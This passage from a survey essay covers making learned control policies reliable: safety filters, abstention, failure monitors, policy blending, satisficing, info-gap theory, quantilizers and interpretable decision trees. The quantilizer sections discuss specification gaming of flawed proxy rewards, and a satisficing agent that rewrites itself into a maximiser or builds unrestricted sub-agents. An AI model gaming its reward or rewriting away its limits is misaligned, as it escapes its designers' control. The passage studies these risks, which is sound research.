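| 30% heavier | 5.0% | 0.349 s | 0.8% | 0.309 s |

The filtered policies stayed stable at every mass and lost only some of their communication savings. A classical controller failed on both machines when they were 30% lighter than modelled. It applied the LQR action and held it for as long as its model predicted a sufficient fall in the Lyapunov function. The lighter machines moved faster than predicted, so the controller held each action too long.

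A steady push on the pendulum shows the gradual pattern more clearly. Every run finished safely, but the filter was active in 26% of steps at a torque of 0.2 newton metres and in 89% at 0.5, a quarter of the motor's maximum. At 0.5, the gaps were also close to the shortest allowed.

These policies trade accuracy for long gaps. With the correct mass, the learned policy let the pendulum stray about 23 times as far from upright as the classical controller did, by the researchers' measure. Much of the filtering in the mass test was avoidable. When Haroon and colleagues varied the mass by up to 40% during training, the filter was hardly ever needed on the lighter machines, and the gaps stayed nearly as long as before.

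The proof behind the fallback covers only the linearised machine near a known balance point. It shows that the Lyapunov function doesn't rise under the LQR action, which doesn't quite guarantee that the tilt stays within its limit. The proof fails for a 12-variable quadrotor. Even the shortest gap is too long, so in the linear model the fallback lets some deviations grow by 19% at each step. The learned policy flew the quadrotor through all the mass and disturbance tests without triggering the filter, so those tests can't show whether the fallback would have saved it.

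### Abstaining when the choice is close

Sometimes the best fallback is to let someone else decide. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that either assign each patient one of two treatments or abstain. A policy that abstains receives the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus $p$, which represents the value of deferring to an expert or a safe default.

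Abstention hedges against changes in the treatments' effects since the data were collected. Suppose the outcomes may have shifted by a total of up to $\alpha$. If the policy commits to one treatment, the whole shift could affect that treatment and lower its outcome by $\alpha$. If the policy abstains and picks a treatment by coin flip, the shift lowers the expected outcome by at most $\alpha/2$. Sawarni and colleagues prove that maximising the worst-case outcome is the same as maximising their abstention reward with $p = \alpha/2$.

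The policy should therefore commit to one treatment only when the expected outcomes differ by more than $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and a patient's expected outcomes are 0.52 and 0.50. Committing to the better treatment guarantees 0.42, while a coin flip guarantees 0.46. For a patient with expected outcomes of 0.70 and 0.50, committing guarantees 0.60 and the coin flip 0.55. In close cases, as the shift grows, the worst-case outcome falls half as fast with the coin flip as it does with committing.

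Abstention also makes learning faster, because close cases take the most data to settle. If the reward includes the bonus, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of patients in the data, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for ordinary methods.

A hospital could use the existing treatment rule whenever the new policy abstains, and adopt the combination only if a test on separate data shows an improvement. In simulations, this procedure kept the rate of false approvals at or below the intended 5%. With 1,000 or more patients, it found better policies than the other methods, but an ordinary method did better with 500 or fewer. The theory covers a single choice between two treatments, so it doesn't yet apply to a robot that makes a long series of connected decisions.

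The position paper *Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions* proposes recording the margin between the best action and the alternatives in every state, and abstaining when that margin is small. It argues that optimisation may be the wrong way to think about safety-critical uses, partly because people may disagree about how bad errors and deferrals are. That difficulty is real, but the result on treatments suggests that we need not abandon optimisation, because an optimal policy also abstains in close cases once its objective allows for a shift of size $\alpha$. People may then disagree about $\alpha$ and the value of deferring, but any rule for abstaining has to settle both somehow.

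A policy may also estimate a large margin where there is none. If a robot has learned that the bottle is always on the left, it can still assign high confidence to reaching left after somebody has moved the bottle.

### Detecting failure from outside the policy

A monitor can look for signs of failure that don't depend on the policy's confidence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor for robot arms that combines two detectors.

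The first detector checks for erratic behaviour. The policies plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. A robot in a familiar situation tends to stick to its plan, while one in trouble may switch back and forth between going left and going right around an obstacle. At each step, the detector samples many possible plans, measures how much their distribution has changed since the previous step, and adds that change to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful practice runs stayed below.

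A robot can also fail without moving erratically, by stalling or by smoothly putting an object in the wrong place. The second detector is a vision-language model that uses video to judge whether the robot is making progress. Each judgment took about 14 seconds, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, the first detector caught eight of ten failures and the second caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. In simulated tasks where most failures were calm, the first detector caught 44% of failures, and both together caught 93%. Agia reports that the system detected over 97% of failures across all the tasks.

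A policy that stops whenever conditions look unfamiliar can stop when it would have succeeded. In a simulated box-closing task with altered boxes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Detectors that compared the scene with familiar scenes raised an alarm in every successful run, so stopping at each alarm would have prevented all of those successes. The consistency detector caught 99% of the failures and raised a false alarm in only 7% of the successes.

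The mathematical guarantee covers only false alarms, and only in conditions like those of the practice runs. With ten practice runs, as in the chair task, no threshold of this kind can guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eleven. The monitor isn't guaranteed to detect a failure, and catching ten out of ten is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Agia notes that the system detects failures as they happen and doesn't predict them. Detection is enough for a robot that can stop pushing a chair, but a drone also needs a safe way to land.

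### Blending a learned policy with a trusted one

The fallbacks described so far replace the learned policy completely for a while. Learning-augmented control instead combines a trusted conventional controller with a learned policy or forecast, which it treats as advice that may be wrong. Researchers judge the combination by its consistency (how well it performs when the advice is good) and its robustness (how badly it can perform when the advice is bad).

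Suppose a gust of wind will push a drone by 1 metre, and a learned forecast predicts the push. The trusted controller ignores the forecast. The combined controller corrects in advance for a fraction $\lambda$ of the predicted push. If the cost is the square of the remaining error, the results are as follows:

| Trust in the forecast, $\lambda$ | Cost if the forecast is right | Cost if it has the wrong direction |
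|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

More trust in the forecast, meaning a larger $\lambda$, improves consistency and worsens robustness. For any fixed $\lambda$ above zero, the cost rises smoothly with the forecast error, but it has no upper limit if the error can be arbitrarily large. The designer can limit the cost by capping the correction or by lowering $\lambda$ as forecasting errors accumulate. Lowering $\lambda$ takes time, so it doesn't prevent the damage from the first bad forecast.

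Averaging the actions of two whole policies is riskier than scaling a forecast. Suppose a system has two state variables and its next state is whatever the policy commands. One policy commands $(4x_2, 0)$ and another commands $(0, 4x_1)$. Either policy alone brings any state to zero in two steps. Their average commands $(2x_2, 2x_1)$, which doubles the distance from zero at every step. So checking that each policy is stable on its own doesn't show that their average is stable.

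Hossain and colleagues tested a more careful way of blending. They start from a policy that an organisation has approved and can't retrain, and add a second policy trained for a new goal. Each policy proposes a normal distribution over actions. The blend raises the two distributions to the powers $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ and multiplies them, so the proposal with less spread counts for more. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the standard deviations are 0.1 for the approved policy and 0.5 for the second, the blended action moves only 4% of the way towards the second proposal, whereas a plain average would move halfway.

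When the second policy was noisy or random, this blend stayed close to the approved policy's performance, while the performance of the plain average and of the second policy alone collapsed. With a sound second policy, the gains were modest. Across 12 combinations of simulated robot and goal, the best blend improved on the approved policy in four, roughly matched it in five and did worse in three. All three were cases where the new goal was speed and the approved policy already made the robot run about as fast as it could.

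A blend of this kind can't make up for a skill the approved policy lacks. In a maze task that the approved policy never solved, no blend solved it either. Weighting by spread limits the influence of a second policy with a wide spread, but a second policy that is wrong and has little spread would still shift the action a long way.

### Does reliability require a causal model?

Filters, fallbacks and adaptive controllers all depend on someone knowing how a change will affect the system. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent with low regret under many shifts must have some of this knowledge. A causal model describes what would happen if someone intervened, for example by closing a valve, and not only which things tend to occur together.

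In this setting, the agent learns which intervention has occurred and then makes a decision. If its regret is low across a rich enough set of interventions, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The model is exact if the regret is zero, and for small regrets its errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret.

The proof finds the points at which the agent's prediction changes. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for correctly predicting whether a pump will fail. An experimenter closes a valve with probability $q$ and otherwise keeps the pump running. The agent is given $q$. If closing the valve makes the pump fail with probability $x$, the best prediction is failure whenever $qx$ exceeds one half. An observer who sees the agent switch its prediction at $q = 0.625$ can work out that $x = 0.8$. An agent without this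 causal knowledge would switch at the wrong point and lose reward.

Low regret under many shifts is therefore a harder standard to meet than optimality under one set of conditions. The robot arm that reached for the salad dressing in its usual place needed causal knowledge only once somebody moved the bottle. However, the theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine the payoff. This assumption fits a prediction or a diagnosis better than it fits a robot, whose every movement changes its next state.

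Low regret under every shift is also a much stronger requirement than the acceptable performance that reliability requires, so the theorem compares optimality in one setting with near-optimality in many. Even a very simple policy can be reliable. The one-variable LQR controller's policy is a single fixed number, yet it tolerates large errors in its actuator. Its regret may be high when the actuator is very strong, but that doesn't matter to an operator who needs only stability.

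The causal knowledge doesn't have to be in the policy either. Haroon and colleagues put a model of the pendulum and a limit on its tilt into the filter, and the learned policy could rely on both. Someone still had to know which quantity to watch and what to do when it got too large. Reliability is harder to achieve than optimality when it means getting nearly the best return under every shift, including shifts no designer has thought of.

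## Should a policy aim for good enough instead of best?

Few operators need near-optimal return under every shift in conditions. A hospital robot that carries blood samples has to deliver them before they spoil, and nobody gains much if they arrive ten minutes before that deadline. A designer who accepts good enough performance can trade the surplus for something else, such as tolerance for errors in the model.

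### Simon's aspiration level

The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for choosing an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. In the 1950s, economic theory mostly assumed that people pick whatever gives them the highest payoff. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon objected that a person would then have to attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and know their probabilities. He saw no evidence that people can do this in situations of any complexity.

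In Simon's simplest alternative to optimizing, a person counts an outcome as satisfactory if it meets their aspiration level. They look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and stop when they find one. This can save a lot of work. In the middle of a chess game, there are about $10^{24}$ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. In two positions that Simon tried, a player who looked only for clearly won positions had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

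The obvious objection is that a person selling a house for at least \$15,000 would still rather get \$25,000 than \$16,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. In that case, the optimal policy can itself be to accept the first offer above a fixed level. Suppose offers are spread evenly between \$10,000 and \$20,000, and waiting for another one costs \$200. The best level $a$ is the one at which the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting:

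$$\frac{(20{,}000 - a)^2}{20{,}000} = 200, \qquad a = 18{,}000$$

A seller who doesn't know how the offers are distributed can't do this calculation and has to set the level some other way.

Simon's reasons for satisficing are limits on knowledge, time and computation, so they seem to weaken as computers get faster. Settling for less than the best also doesn't make a policy robust. For Doyle's example, the best controller the gradient search found was suboptimal but still fragile.

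### Robust satisficing

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) gives a different reason to aim for good enough. Sometimes we lack knowledge about the world that no amount of computation can supply. The paper recommends robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome you need, then choosing the option that would still achieve it under the largest error in your estimates. Someone saving for retirement would choose the investments that will produce a million dollars under the widest range of conditions, instead of those with the highest expected return.

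The formal version is Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory. Let $\hat u$ be the best estimate of some unknown quantity, $R(d,u)$ the return of policy $d$ if the true value is $u$, and $r$ the required return. The robustness of the policy is

$$\hat h(d) = \max\{\, h : R(d,u) \ge r \ \text{ for every } u \text{ within } h \text{ of } \hat u \,\}$$

Suppose a company needs a drone to deliver at least 6 parcels an hour. The wind may exceed the forecast by anything up to 6 metres per second, and the company's best guess is that it will do so by 1 on average. Three policies are available:

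| Policy | Parcels per hour if the wind exceeds the forecast by $h$ | Expected | Worst case | Largest $h$ that still allows 6 parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $12 - 2h$ | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Medium | $9 - 0.75h$ | 8.25 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 5 | none |

A planner who maximises the expected number of parcels picks the fast policy. A worst-case planner picks the slow one, which never meets the requirement. A planner who uses robust satisficing picks the medium policy.

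This choice doesn't require any probabilities, but here it also maximises the probability of success. Whatever the distribution of the wind, an excess of at most 4 is at least as likely as an excess of at most 3, so the medium policy is at least as likely to meet the requirement as the fast one.

Robustness can also help when several options look equally good. Schwartz and colleagues describe a student choosing between excellent colleges whose differences in quality are smaller than the errors in judging them. A biology department with three professors in the student's field would still be satisfactory if one left, but a department with only one would not. Designers face the same situation when policies have similar scores but differ greatly in robustness, as the learned controllers for the flexible aircraft did.

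### Objections to info-gap theory

The choice depends heavily on the requirement. Under robust satisficing, a designer would choose the fast policy if the company needs more than 7.2 parcels an hour and the slow one if it needs exactly 5. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objected that the Schwartz paper takes "good enough" as given, although setting that level is the hard part. A designer can plot robustness against the requirement to see how much tolerance is lost with each extra parcel, but someone still has to pick a point on the curve.

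A more damaging criticism is that info-gap theory assesses a policy only near the estimate $\hat u$. It measures how far conditions can move from $\hat u$ in any direction before the policy fails. Suppose policy X works in winds from 1 metre per second below the forecast to 10 above it, and policy Y works from 2 below to 2 above. Info-gap theory ranks Y higher because Y tolerates an error of 2 in either direction and X tolerates only 1, even though X works over a range of 11 metres per second and Y over a range of 4.

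Y is the more reliable policy only if winds between 1 and 2 below the forecast are more likely than winds between 2 and 10 above it. That may be true when the forecast is good, but Schwartz and colleagues recommend robust satisficing for radical uncertainty, where the estimate may be poor and there is little reason to think the truth lies close to it. Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, calls the method "utterly unsuitable" for such cases.

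The criticism applies to this way of measuring robustness. A designer could instead prefer the policy that works over the widest range of conditions, an approach that Sniedovich's review traces to at least 1972. But to compare ranges, the designer has to decide how much each part counts, which is hard without some idea of which conditions are more likely. *Tough enough?* (2022), a philosophical assessment of robust satisficing in policy analysis, asks whether the rule gets its plausibility from probabilities that its users have supposedly given up. The rule seems to do so in the comparison of X and Y.

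Sniedovich also disputes that the rule is new. According to *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, its measure of robustness is a simple case of Abraham Wald's maximin model, which is the worst-case rule. Suppose a policy scores $h$ if it meets the requirement everywhere within $h$ of the estimate, and 0 if it fails anywhere in that region. Maximising this worst-case score over policies and values of $h$ gives the robust satisficing choice. Schwartz and colleagues call the worst-case rule only "a kind of cousin". Sniedovich is right mathematically, but the rules differ in practice. In the drone example, a planner who judges policies by the worst-case number of parcels chooses a different one from a planner who judges them by the largest tolerable error.

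Schwartz and colleagues admit that robust satisficing is still a form of maximising, because it maximises confidence in a good enough outcome. A defender of expected utility could add robustness to the utility function and maximise the result. Schwartz and colleagues reply that the enlarged function would also rest on a best model, for instance of how much returns vary, and that this model may be wrong in ways nobody knows. They would therefore set an acceptable level for the enlarged function and ask how wrong the model could be before the outcome falls below it. The process ends when people judge what they know and what they don't. This reply supports maximising confidence in a good enough outcome, but it does not weaken the case for optimisation in general.

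### Quantilizers

Robust satisficing assumes that the designer can recognise an acceptable outcome. If the reward is a flawed proxy, a policy can score well and still do harm. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how far the search for a high score can go, an idea summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as how often a skilled human would take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of those at random in proportion to $D$. At $q = 1$ it imitates the human, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions the human might take.

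Cutting the distribution to a fraction $q$ and rescaling it can raise the probability of any action by a factor of at most $1/q$, so the quantilizer's probabilities satisfy $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

If one in a million of the trusted human's actions is disastrous, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has at most a one in 100,000 chance of taking a disastrous action. The risk reaches that limit if every disastrous action scores in the top tenth. A maximiser has no such limit, because a flaw in the reward could give a disastrous action the highest score, and the maximiser would then take it every time.

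The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

A simpler method has a similar guarantee. The blog post *explained simply quantilizers* points out that drawing $N$ actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best is almost as good. An action must be drawn to be chosen, and the chance of drawing it is at most $N$ times its original probability. Choosing the best of ten therefore raises the risk at most tenfold.

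### Where the bound stops helping

The bound can fail badly if the quantilizer chooses one step at a time. Suppose a disaster requires six specific actions in a row, and the trusted human takes each of them one time in ten, independently. The human's risk is one in a million. But if each of these actions scores in the top tenth at its step, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes all six, and the disaster is certain. If the quantilizer chooses among whole plans instead, its risk is again at most ten times the human's.

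The derivation also assumes that no action has a hidden benefit. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden harm of 1 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 1, so that the average harm is zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ takes only harmful actions, and its average harm is 1. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to cases where the hidden benefits have a known upper limit. If neither benefits nor harms have a limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

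Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. One reward encouraged a car to stay far to the right instead of reaching the finish quickly, another encouraged a hopping robot to lean forward, and the third let a pinball player score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on the better human demonstrations did better at the true objective than a policy trained to maximise the reward. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the car and pinball tasks. Only the hopping robot quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly did better than imitation, even though the theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. Too little data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

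Choosing $q$ is difficult too. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the policy fails, possibly suddenly. With a base risk of one in a million, the guarantee is worthless once $q$ falls to one in a million. The base risk is also hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that it is no higher than one in a million, a tester would need to observe about three million independent human actions without a disaster.

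Some theoretical work supports optimising only partway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents with limited knowledge of the true objective. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy for that objective causes a catastrophe, while one with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on present performance.

### Can a satisficer become a maximiser?

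A satisficer that can rewrite itself or build other agents might not remain a satisficer. The blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a maximiser never has lower expected utility than a satisficer with the same utility function. If the satisficer's target is hard to reach, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach it.

A reader of the post gave the example of an agent that is content with any option whose expected value is at least 9. A coin toss decides whether it gets a prize of 8 or an offer of 9, which it can decline to get 10 instead. A satisficer would accept the 9, so the agent's expected value before the toss is 8.5, which is below its target. If it rewrote itself as a maximiser, it would meet the target, because it would decline the 9 and its expected value would be exactly 9.

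An agent that plans ahead to decline the 9 already behaves like a maximiser in this situation. Capping the utility at 9 removes the agent's reason to rewrite itself, because a prize of 10 is then worth no more than 9. But the agent is still maximising the capped utility, and could take extreme measures to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. A satisficer that has already met its target has no reason either to become a maximiser or to avoid becoming one, because the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes.

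Quantilizers offer a better answer than satisficers. MIRI notes that maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If a trusted engineer would build an unrestricted maximiser in one project out of a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that chooses among whole projects would do so in at most one out of 100,000. But a quantilizer still has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too, according to *Embedded Agency*. This matters for an agent that writes software and could start another program with no such limit, but not for a fixed network that balances a pendulum.

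*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) restricts new behaviour more directly. Its design takes control away from the optimising policy whenever the value the agent expects falls to a set threshold. With a suitable setting, the optimising policy is provably never the first to take any given simple kind of action.

### Leaving a choice among near-equals

A policy can also recommend several actions and let a person choose. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) calls this a set-valued policy, because it assigns each state a set of actions. But small losses add up, so checking each decision separately isn't enough. If each choice gives up 0.005 of a year of healthy life, ten such choices give up 0.05.

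Song and Marrero therefore limit the total loss. For each plausible model $M$, they compare the best achievable value $V^\star_M$ with the value of the worst series of choices that the sets $\Pi$ allow:

$$\max_M \Big[\, V^\star_M - \min_{\pi \in \Pi} V^\pi_M \,\Big] \le \Delta$$

They then add as many actions as they can while proving that the loss stays within $\Delta$. This standard differs from robust satisficing, which requires the same fixed outcome under all conditions. If a patient's prospects are poor under every treatment, every plan may fall short of a fixed target, but a plan can still come close to the best available.

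Song and Marrero's case study concerns drugs for high blood pressure in US adults aged 40 to 60 who have not had a heart attack or stroke. A simulated doctor chooses once a year for ten years among up to 196 combinations of drug classes, including no treatment. The forecasts of blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol are uncertain. They give each forecast a range and assign no probabilities to the values within it.

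The loss limit is 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, so the limit is about eleven days in full health. It is based on research that found a difference of 0.03 on a standard health scale to be clinically important, and it assumes that the difference lasts one year.

The patients in the study represent 66.5 million adults, of whom 32.0 million at some point have more than one permissible treatment. For 93.6% of these 32.0 million, Song and Marrero could certify a plan that offers alternatives and stays within the limit under every forecast in the range. When they built the plans as if the central forecasts were exact, only 0.2% of the plans met the limit across the range. In the plans that failed, the largest loss they found had a median of 0.30 QALYs, ten times the limit. Treatments that are nearly equal under the central forecasts can therefore differ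 widely when those forecasts are wrong.

Within the certified plans, a doctor can consider things the model leaves out, such as a patient's side effects or dislike of changing pills. If doctors always pick the treatment with the highest expected QALYs, patients change their drug combination about four times in ten years. Choosing for continuity instead prevents 1.6 of those changes and loses 0.0023 QALYs, less than a day. Of the adults with alternatives, 98.4% can avoid at least one class of drug throughout the plan. Patients don't have to state their preferences in advance, because the guarantee covers every way of choosing from the sets, including a different choice each year.

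All of these benefits are calculated, since no doctors or patients have used the plans yet. The main analysis also treats the drugs' effects as known. If a drug works less well than the model assumes, the true loss could exceed 0.03 QALYs.

Song and Marrero proved that for 3.4% of the 32.0 million adults, no plan meets the limit, even one that offers no choice. Most of these patients have a low predicted risk of heart attack and stroke. A low forecast can favour few drugs and a high forecast much more intensive treatment, so no single plan comes close enough to the best under both. Better forecasts would probably help. In a test group of 244 patients, at least 155 had certified alternatives when the forecast ranges were twice as wide as in the main analysis, at least 234 at the original width, and all 244 at half the width.

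## Must people be able to understand a policy before they trust it?

A doctor who picks from Song and Marrero's certified treatments has to trust a calculation that few doctors could check. Many researchers think people should be able to follow how a model reaches its decisions, at least when the stakes are high. How much people need to understand depends on what they want to do with that understanding.

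Different people need to understand different things about a policy that sets an insulin pump's dose. An engineer looking for faults needs to inspect the whole rule, including the parts that ordinary patients never trigger. A nurse who wants to predict what the pump will do during a fever needs to know how the dose responds to a few variables. A patient contesting yesterday's dose needs the inputs and reasoning behind that decision, perhaps to show that the pump used the wrong body weight. A court assigning responsibility also needs to know who approved the policy and what they knew about its flaws. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it.

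### What "interpretable" can mean

Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input and each number in it has a meaning people can grasp. Some methods leave the model opaque and explain its decisions afterwards, for instance by highlighting the pixels that most affected the output.

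A model can be simulatable without being decomposable, or the reverse. A rule with three comparisons is simulatable, but it isn't decomposable if one of them checks whether "feature 12" is below 14,173 and nobody knows what feature 12 measures. The type of model doesn't determine how easy it is to read, either. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites Lipton's point that a compact neural network can be easier to read than a very deep decision tree.

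Lipton also asked what trust means. If it only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. But people may also care about which cases the model gets wrong, and whether a human would have got them right.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation added to a model afterwards can't be fully faithful to it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

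Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. It is secret and may draw on more than 130 factors. A one-sentence rule was about as accurate on data from Florida. The rule predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check that rule against their own record and point out a typing error.

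Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such rules to exist. Data are limited and noisy, so many models usually fit them about equally well. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy near 70%, chance alone moves a score by about 1.4 percentage points, so a test often can't separate models that differ by one point. If the set of nearly equal models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one, though finding it may take a lot of computation.

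### Does the argument carry over to policies?

Sequential tasks can also have many equally good solutions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to copy the same optimal taxi driver in a small simulated city. The networks differed only in the random numbers used in training. When the task was to complete five jobs, 82 of them behaved identically, yet a standard measure of input importance gave different rankings for different networks. The set of equally good policies is therefore large, at least here, but the paper didn't check whether it included a simple one.

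Kohler and colleagues report that Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved in 2022 that a small decision tree can solve certain mazes optimally. Each question in such a tree compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, and Kohler and colleagues object that nobody has shown that people can read it.

The argument is weaker for policies than for classifiers because a policy makes many decisions in a row. If a policy picks the right action 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step runs. A single mistake can lead it into states it never encountered in training, so two policies that agree almost everywhere can have very different returns. Rudin's claim also concerns data whose variables have clear meanings, whereas many policies start from camera images. So the argument gives designers a good reason to look for a readable policy,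 but they still have to measure its return.

### Copying a network into a tree

One way to look is to train a neural network first and then copy it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
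2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Run the tree, which makes its own mistakes and so reaches new states. Record what the network would have done in them.
4. Fit a new tree to all the records so far, repeat from step 3, and keep the best tree.

When VIPER fits a tree, it draws each recorded state $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the network's expected return from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows its usual policy. The difference is the return lost by taking the worst action in that state. If the worst action loses 0.1 on a straight road and 10 at the edge of a cliff, the tree trains on the cliff 100 times as often as on the road, relative to how often each appears in the records.

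An example adapted from the paper shows why this weighting matters. A robot in a corridor can earn a reward of 30 by walking left to a door and going through it, as the network does, or 29.5 by walking to the right-hand end. A copy that always walks left matches the network everywhere except at the door, but it earns nothing because it never goes through. Always walking right would earn the copy 29.5, even though its actions would differ from the network's almost everywhere.

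In the Atari game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions) to match the network's perfect score of 21. The same procedure without the weights needed 7,967. VIPER needed only 127 nodes to score 20, about a sixth as many as for 21. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart. For a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes, too large for anyone to read as a whole, still earned 4% less than the network.

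Later work found weaknesses in the method. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree trained to copy a network performs poorly when no tree can approximate that network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

### What readability costs

Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 small policies by copying trained networks into trees, linear rules and smaller networks. They rewrote the policies as plain Python programs and measured each program's length and the time it takes to choose one action, as stand-ins for human effort. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, simplifying the policy up to a point did not reduce reward. The best trade-off came from a small network in Lunar Lander and from a tree in Pong. None of the small policies solved Seaquest,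 a game with 180 state variables. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cut a tree for the pole-balancing task from eight final actions to six without losing reward, but found that cutting too far reduces it.

The losses can be much larger. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, copied policies from three learning algorithms into three kinds of readable model. The trees matched two Ms. Pac-Man policies almost exactly and kept 99% and 103% of the return of two policies for the game RoadRunner. The results for Lunar Lander, as a share of the original policy's return, were less even:

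| Original trained with | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 82% | 99% | −258% |
| A2C | 55% | 45% | −599% |
| DQN | 46% | 198% | −1,471% |

Logistic regression computes a score for each action and picks the highest. Linear regression computes a single number and rounds it to the number of an action. That makes little sense here, because action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine, so an average of left and right fires the main engine. The 198% mostly reflects a weak original. As in the corridor, agreement with the original is a poor guide to return. In the same row, the tree chose the same action as the original in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%, yet the tree earned far less.

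### Can people use the tree?

Kohler and colleagues used no human readers, and the pruning paper says that user studies are still needed. Qian and colleagues asked 50 participants which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would take in four situations. Their study followed an earlier one by Qian and Zhao (2025) of 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, reported in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*.

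In one question, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. The tree from the 2025 paper checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. All three conditions hold, so the tree selects action 7. A correct answer shows only that the participant can follow the tree's branches. The features are neural network outputs with no known meaning, so the participant still couldn't say what the policy would do in a different maze, or whether action 7 was a good move.

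The 2026 study also used questions that fit the 2025 tree. The newer tree starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81, so the participants' trust ratings don't apply to it. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to three levels to make them legible but scored the full trees, so the scores don't apply to the printed versions.

Putting a decision tree into words doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) bases written explanations on a tree copied from a policy. When Qian and colleagues had a language model explain a Ms. Pac-Man decision, the explanation was that feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs.

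A copy can still expose a major fault. One tree copied from a Ms. Pac-Man policy consisted of a single action, because the policy had chosen that action in all 173,506 recorded states. Counting the actions would also have shown this.

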